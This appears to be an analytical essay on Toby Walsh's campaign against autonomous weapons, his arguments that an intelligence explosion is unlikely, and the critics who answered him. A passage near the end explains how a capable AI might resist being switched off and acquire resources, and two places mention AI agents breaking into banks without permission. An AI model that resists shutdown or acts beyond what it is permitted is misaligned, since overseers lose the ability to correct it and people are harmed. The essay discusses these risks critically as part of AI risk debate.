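Two days after the first letter came out, Jai Galliott, a military robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Walsh replied on 14 August in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015).

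Galliott argued that no robot kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh called this false, citing a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas which, he wrote, has an automatic mode that kills people up to four kilometres away. But the two men meant different things by intervention. Galliott accepted that nobody needs to oversee such a weapon while it is in use, and Walsh would hardly deny that somebody built it and switched it on. They disagree about whether a commander who sends out a machine has thereby decided on each death.

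Galliott also pointed out that such weapons already exist. The Australian navy has guns that detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and nobody objects, because there are hardly any civilians far out at sea. Walsh replied that the letter covers only offensive weapons, and that states can ban weapons that already exist. They banned anti-personnel mines and have since destroyed 46 million of them. He is right on the second point, but "offensive" is a poor way to draw the line, because the Korean sentry gun he wants to ban guards a border. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, makes a clearer distinction between weapons that fire at missiles and weapons that fire at people.

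According to *Science News*, Walsh claims in the book that military AI could save many lives if governments banned killer robots and arms developers used automation to improve defensive equipment. An anti-missile gun has to react faster than a person can, and a robot that clears mines spares a soldier the risk. The benefit is plausible, but better defences can also make a government more willing to start a conflict.

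Galliott suspected that the signatories really feared sentient robots, which he thought impossible. Walsh answered, correctly, that the letter never mentions sentience. But he later named a law after the actor who played the Terminator, which is likely to cause some confusion on this point.

The last objection matters most. Galliott thought UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them and go on laying mines. Walsh listed successful bans on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers, and argued that stigma limits the use of a weapon even where some states break the rules. The record is more mixed than Walsh suggests. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but Walsh himself calls autonomous weapons "a military dream" in his book *2062*. And in the winter of 2025–26 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had given up mines when they felt safe,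 left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

Walsh complained, fairly, that Galliott never said where an arms race would end. But he overstated the ban's support when he listed the US Department of Defense among its backers "for the time being". By October, a campaigner at the UN had told the *Guardian* that the United States wanted "to keep the option open".

### Verification, definition and the laws of war

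A harder problem, which Walsh raised himself in the CNN article, is that nobody can tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. Tesla had just enabled its cars to drive themselves on the highway with a software update, and an update could also make a weapon autonomous. Inspectors can count missiles and test for chemicals, but a drone that selected its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a soldier steered. A government could sign the treaty and keep its pilots while storing software that would let the weapons operate without them.

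Walsh answers that even a partly effective ban is worth having. In *'Killer robots' will be nothing like the movies show* (2022), he says that it would prevent arms companies from openly selling the weapons. That would make them harder to get for terrorists and small states, which mostly buy the weapons they use. It would not reassure the great powers about each other, and they are the most able to pursue an arms race.

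Defining what a ban would cover is also difficult. One British campaigner complained in 2015 that Britain had promised its weapons would always be under human control without explaining whether this meant an operator, a supervisor or just the person who switched the weapon on. Walsh calls the question of definition a distraction in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, which he sent to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023. He says that UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define them, and that an informal line will emerge for autonomous weapons as well. He expects it to allow today's fire-and-forget missiles but not weapons that act alone for minutes, hours or days. The comparison is weak because autonomy, unlike whether a weapon is nuclear, is a matter of degree, and a few more minutes of it are easy to add.

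Other critics argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. The journalist Evan Ackerman wrote that nobody could prevent armed robots, so engineers should make them ethical. Gizmodo quotes his article and disputes it. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015) argued that researchers should work on the problem and that governments should base their decisions on experiments.

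In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), Walsh replied that robots could not yet distinguish combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that people could hack any robot that learned to do so. The danger of hacking looks greater now that AI agents break into banks. His other reply is weaker now. He thought it would take decades to work out how to program ethical behaviour, but the language models of 2026 learn from examples and can explain proportionality. It is much harder to say whether a small drone can apply it with a blurred camera and no radio link.

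By 2018 Walsh was calling this the "most interesting and challenging argument" for the weapons. In *2062*, he lists among their attractions to the military that they will not commit atrocities, but a few paragraphs later he writes that they will not hesitate to commit genocide. Both can be true of a machine that follows every order, because how lawfully it acts depends on the person giving the orders.

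Walsh's best reply came in the 2023 evidence. A person could choose the target and fire, and the weapon could act on its own only to call off the attack if it found that the target was not legitimate. An army would then get much of the extra accuracy without handing over the decision to kill. Walsh also argues there that people should keep that decision because only humans can be held to account.

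### The weapons and the talks in 2026

The simple weapons arrived roughly when Walsh expected. In 2022 he said they were "starting to turn up" in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh. Tegmark says in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that they are killing civilians and spreading to "bad actors". But he is a campaigner and gives no figures, and it is hard to know how often a machine has chosen the target. Armies also use AI to suggest targets that a person then approves, which the 2015 letter did not cover. Many Ukrainian drones are borderline cases, because the pilot picks the target but the drone flies the last stretch alone in case jamming cuts the radio link. *2062* had already called that link the weakest part of a Predator.

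Political support has grown as well. Walsh counted 19 governments in favour of a ban in March 2017 and 28 in 2019. By November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, which need not be a complete ban (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on killer robots. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some had objected to the word "negotiate". The countries also left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Every decision needs consensus, so the United States and Russia, which have the technology and are reluctant to limit it, can block anything stronger. Walsh complained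 in 2023 that Russia was using the consensus rule to stall.

The Future of Life Institute wants the frustrated majority to move the talks elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict sales and add to the stigma against them, but it would leave the main competitors free to compete in building the weapons.

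The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. In 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of cheap drones, and the Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. The planned command supports Walsh's expectation that armies would compete in this technology, although its name alone doesn't show that its drones will choose their own targets.

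Walsh was too optimistic about the ban. *'Killer robots' will start slaughtering people if they're not banned soon* (Sulleyman, 2017) reports that he told a UN meeting in November 2017 that he was "quite confident" of one and worried only that people might have to die first. If Tegmark is right, people have died, and there is still no ban. The chance to act in advance has also mostly gone. Walsh had warned in March 2017 that nobody could close this "Pandora's box" once the weapons had a foothold in the military. However, no programmer has yet sent thousands of these weapons to massacre a population, and nobody has shown that their capability doubles on any schedule.

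In his 2023 evidence, Walsh suggests starting with autonomous weapons aimed at people and autonomous nuclear weapons, where agreement might be easier. The Geneva process allows for this approach. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, expects it to determine which weapons humanitarian law can forbid outright and which ones states may keep under regulation.

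## The argument against runaway superintelligence

The most famous warnings about AI in the years before Walsh's book were about machines that are too clever, whereas he worries about weapons that are too stupid for a battlefield. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* reports that in 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that Hawking told the BBC full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking expected AI to redesign itself faster and faster until people could not compete. Bostrom also thought machines would not stay at the human level for long.

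In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. He denied only that intelligence would run away by itself. He thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

That paper sets out his case in six arguments. In an extract from *2062* on Scroll.in, Walsh says he discussed "many" of the technical objections to a singularity in his last book, which, judging by its date, is *It's Alive!*, and he promises more detail and some new arguments. The 2017 version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, from the same year as *It's Alive!*, makes the same six arguments in nearly the same words, but drops a dubious claim that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. The details below come from the paper and, where stated, from *2062*.

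### What would count as a singularity

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. However, a machine could redesign itself to become more intelligent without its intelligence growing exponentially.

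The name "singularity" is misleading, as Walsh points out. In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it stops being finite or well behaved. For example, 1/(1 − t) equals 10 when t is 0.9 and 1,000 when t is 0.999, but has no finite value at t = 1. Many people who predict a singularity claim only exponential growth, which stays finite at every moment. The function 2^t reaches 1,024 at t = 10 and passes a million at t = 20. Even so, intelligence that doubled every month would soon far exceed human intelligence.

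Walsh also notes that exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" depends on how one measures it. He assumes for the sake of argument that a reasonable scale exists.

### Dogs, cockroaches and people

Walsh disagrees with people who infer that computers will get smarter because they keep getting faster. He argues that a dog with a faster brain would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

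*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers Walsh point by point. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had raised much the same objections in 2015, but he leans towards thinking a singularity will happen. He writes that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of chess lessons. He adds that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster. This comparison assumes that the speech program already exists, and a dog has no equivalent for chess.

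Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) have a better answer in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI at or above the human level. They find Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". They note, for example, that engineers may one day copy a human brain in software. Speeding up that copy would produce a fast-thinking person, who can play chess. Experience is also less of an obstacle than Walsh thought, since AlphaZero got all its experience of chess within a day by playing itself. Walsh's dog example is a good reply to people who expect intelligence from faster chips alone, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is already intelligent and then speeds up.

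Walsh next asks why runaway growth should begin at the human level. He describes a spectrum of intelligence from cockroach through mouse to human, on which people occupy a range, and asks whether the machine must pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Some proponents answer that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can itself design new intelligence.

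Walsh goes further in *2062*, arguing that the tipping point is unlikely to lie below the human level, because people could then have already simulated a machine at that level and started the process. He adds that it may lie so far above the human level that people can never build a machine that reaches it.

Yampolskiy defends human level as the starting point with the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what Turing's general machine can. But a phone with unlimited memory could compute the same things, and phones do not redesign themselves. Everitt and colleagues instead borrow an idea from Tegmark. Bacteria evolve both their bodies and their behaviour, people can redesign what they know but not their bodies, and an AGI could redesign both its software and its hardware. This is a reason to expect fast improvement, but it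 doesn't establish the level at which that improvement would start.

Skill at AI research is probably the level that matters. People do that research now, so a machine that does it as well as they do adds to the workforce, even if it is very bad at something else.

### Learning a task and learning to learn

Walsh counted his third argument, about "meta-intelligence", among the strongest. He says that believers in a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, mostly through larger data sets and networks, but recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning. In *2062* his example is Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people but did not get any faster at learning it. Humans find this kind of improvement hard too, and their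 scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

He was arguing against the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people could probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get something better. Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation.

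Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. Since nobody knows whether improvement is possible, he calls this objection "probably the strongest". His reply is correct about superintelligence but leaves out the machines that come before it. Walsh's examples also have a gap, because each system does only one thing well. Deep Speech 2, for example, could not do AI research because it could only transcribe speech.

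### Gains that shrink

Improvement may also get harder. Walsh observes that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then stall. If each generation of a self-improving machine gained only half as much as the one before, it could improve for ever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as they do in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

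The table compares these two cases with steady growth of 50 per cent a step. All three start at a level of 1 and rise to 1.5 in the first step.

| Steps | Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | Growth of 50 per cent a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.02 | about 58 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | about 7.5 | a number with 177 digits |

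Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling, and his series refutes Walsh's bound. But the series grows too slowly to produce an explosion. It would take more than a trillion trillion steps to reach the level that steady growth reaches in ten.

The table leaves out how long each step takes. Suppose that the first 50 per cent step takes a year, and that a machine 1.5 times as intelligent finishes the next one in two-thirds of the time. The steps then last 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 4/9 of a year and so on, for a total of three years. At the end of each step, t years from the start, the machine's intelligence is 1/(1 − t/3) times its starting level. This curve has a true mathematical singularity at three years, of the sort that Walsh said many proponents do not claim. No real machine could follow the curve to its end, because making chips and running experiments take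 time however fast the machine thinks.

Walsh adds that the problems may get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake" and argued that scientists need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system. Yampolskiy thinks it is just as possible that a smarter machine will make more valuable discoveries, but neither side offers measurements.

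The philosopher David Thorstad later took Walsh's side. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough and thinks we should consider the singularity unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges. That is a reasonable rule for what to believe, but people also have to decide what to prepare for. Everitt and colleagues point out that a city may build earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is fairly unlikely.

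### Physical limits and impossible problems

Any machine must obey the laws of physics, and Walsh suspects that intelligence may have limits of its own. He compares such a limit to Dunbar's number. Primates' brain size has been observed to correlate with the size of their social groups, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admits that nobody knows whether a limit on intelligence lies near the human level or far above it.

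Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far away to matter. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed it would do about 2,700 years of mental work in a day, even if it were no cleverer than a person. Walsh expected superhuman machines, so he must have thought the limit was above the human level. The argument rules out endless growth, but people could lose control of a machine long before it reached the limit.

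The last of the six arguments comes from the theory of computation. Each new term on Jevons's logic piano doubled the number of combinations, so a machine that checks them all needs twice the speed to handle one more term. Some problems grow faster still, and mathematicians have proved that others are undecidable, which means no computer can solve them. Walsh accepts that these results mostly concern the worst case and that AI often finds good enough answers by shortcuts, but he maintains that the shortcuts have limits too.

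Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He is right, and people face the same barriers. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers could avoid most of these barriers. Quantum computers cannot decide undecidable problems, and nobody has shown that they can solve the hardest search problems quickly.

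### AI research done by AI

AI now helps to improve deep learning, whereas in 2016 Walsh could say that every improvement had come from people thinking hard about it. In May 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's general-purpose Gemini models to improve computer programs. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

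This weakens the meta-intelligence argument as Walsh used it. He thought a machine's skill at tasks gave it no way to improve machine learning. For a general-purpose model, improving machine learning is another task, and Gemini's skill at writing programs helped speed up its own training. Walsh himself says in *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, an August 2026 interview in the Walsroder Zeitung, that AI helps him with proofs and that scientists who do not use it will not be able to compete.

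However, AlphaEvolve did not start a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. People chose the problem and set the test, and the new program did the same arithmetic faster without changing how Gemini learns. The saving of 1 per cent is also small, and it does not show that the next one will be easier to find.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a much stronger effect in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). AI agents first make a fictional company's research 50 per cent faster. Each generation then helps to build the next, and the research speeds up many times over until the company has a superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario is not evidence, but it describes the feedback that Walsh said was missing.

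Faster research would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks infinitely fast can only double the project's speed. A machine that chose its experiments well enough to need fewer of them would also save some of the waiting. But if each discovery is harder to find than the last, the extra speed might only keep progress steady. The dispute is now about how quickly returns diminish, and nobody yet has a long enough record of AI improving AI to know.

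### Danger without a singularity

Walsh concluded in 2016 that without a singularity, the effect of AI might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists expected. This doesn't follow from his arguments, because a superhuman machine would still be superhuman if people built it slowly.

In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the two main routes to catastrophe are people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. The first does not require AI to improve itself. A model needs only enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a biological weapon, and autonomous weapons are dangerous even when they have little intelligence. Everitt and colleagues add social manipulation and shifts in power to the harms that AGI could cause without a singularity.

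The second route depends more on a machine's goals than on growth in its intelligence. Everitt and colleagues explain Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine will not become benevolent just by becoming clever. A machine can also achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources. A capable machine could therefore resist being switched off even if its intelligence never grew again.

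How fast AI improves still matters because it determines how much warning people get. If it improves slowly, they can find and correct a fault in a weak model before building a stronger one. If Walsh is right to doubt runaway growth, people have more time to make these corrections, but they still have to make them.

### What Walsh thinks now

Since 2017, Walsh's views on AI's timing and danger have changed much more than his view of runaway growth. The 2017 version of his paper put superhuman AI 30 or 40 years away, in 2047 to 2057. In his book *2062*, which took its title from his survey of experts, he more cautiously predicted that machines would need "at least half a century" even to match people. In Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, from around the winter of 2025–26, he writes that he might now call the book *2042*.

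His view of the danger changed later and more abruptly. In 2018 he put the odds of robots wiping out humanity at virtually nil, according to a review of *2062* on the blog Mal Warwick on Books, and gave ten reasons why a singularity was not inevitable. *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) still "begins and ends with a sermon against panic", Dao writes. In the Big Issue, Walsh gives three reasons for not fearing superintelligent AI: intelligence brings wisdom and humility, companies and governments are already superintelligent, and competition keeps any single intelligence from dominating.

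These are weak reasons. The first contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and Walsh's only evidence for it is the remark that the smartest people know how little they know. Companies consist of people, who can refuse orders and go to prison. Competition restrains Apple and Samsung, but it also drives the arms race that Walsh fears in autonomous weapons.

Within a year, Walsh had published *God AI* (Walsh, 2026), a book about extinction. The publisher advertises it with the question of what happens when AI "hits the singularity" and can improve itself. Bill Browne, who reviewed it in The Point, reports that Walsh takes the risk to the species seriously and expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. Walsh still gives reasons why it might never come. One is that bees are intelligent, yet nobody imagines that they could create something smarter than a bee. But people, unlike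 bees, have already built machines that beat them at Go.

In *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract that Live Science published on 5 December, Walsh considers how a badly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI could end in disaster. Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a machine that followed instructions that literally would be clever without being wise. This is hard to reconcile with what Walsh told the Big Issue's readers.

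Walsh's main reassurance is now about power. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Walsh responded by listing five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. He thinks superintelligence is "still perhaps some distance away", though he admits that AI has just solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

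Walsh rates Bostrom's scenario of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips among the less likely, because a superintelligence would not necessarily have the power to carry out its plans. It would need planning permission for its factories, and activists would block the bulldozers. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, which appears to describe the same list, also mentions engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation. None of these requires planning permission. The AI agents that broke into banks in 2026 also acted without permission, and they were far from superintelligent.
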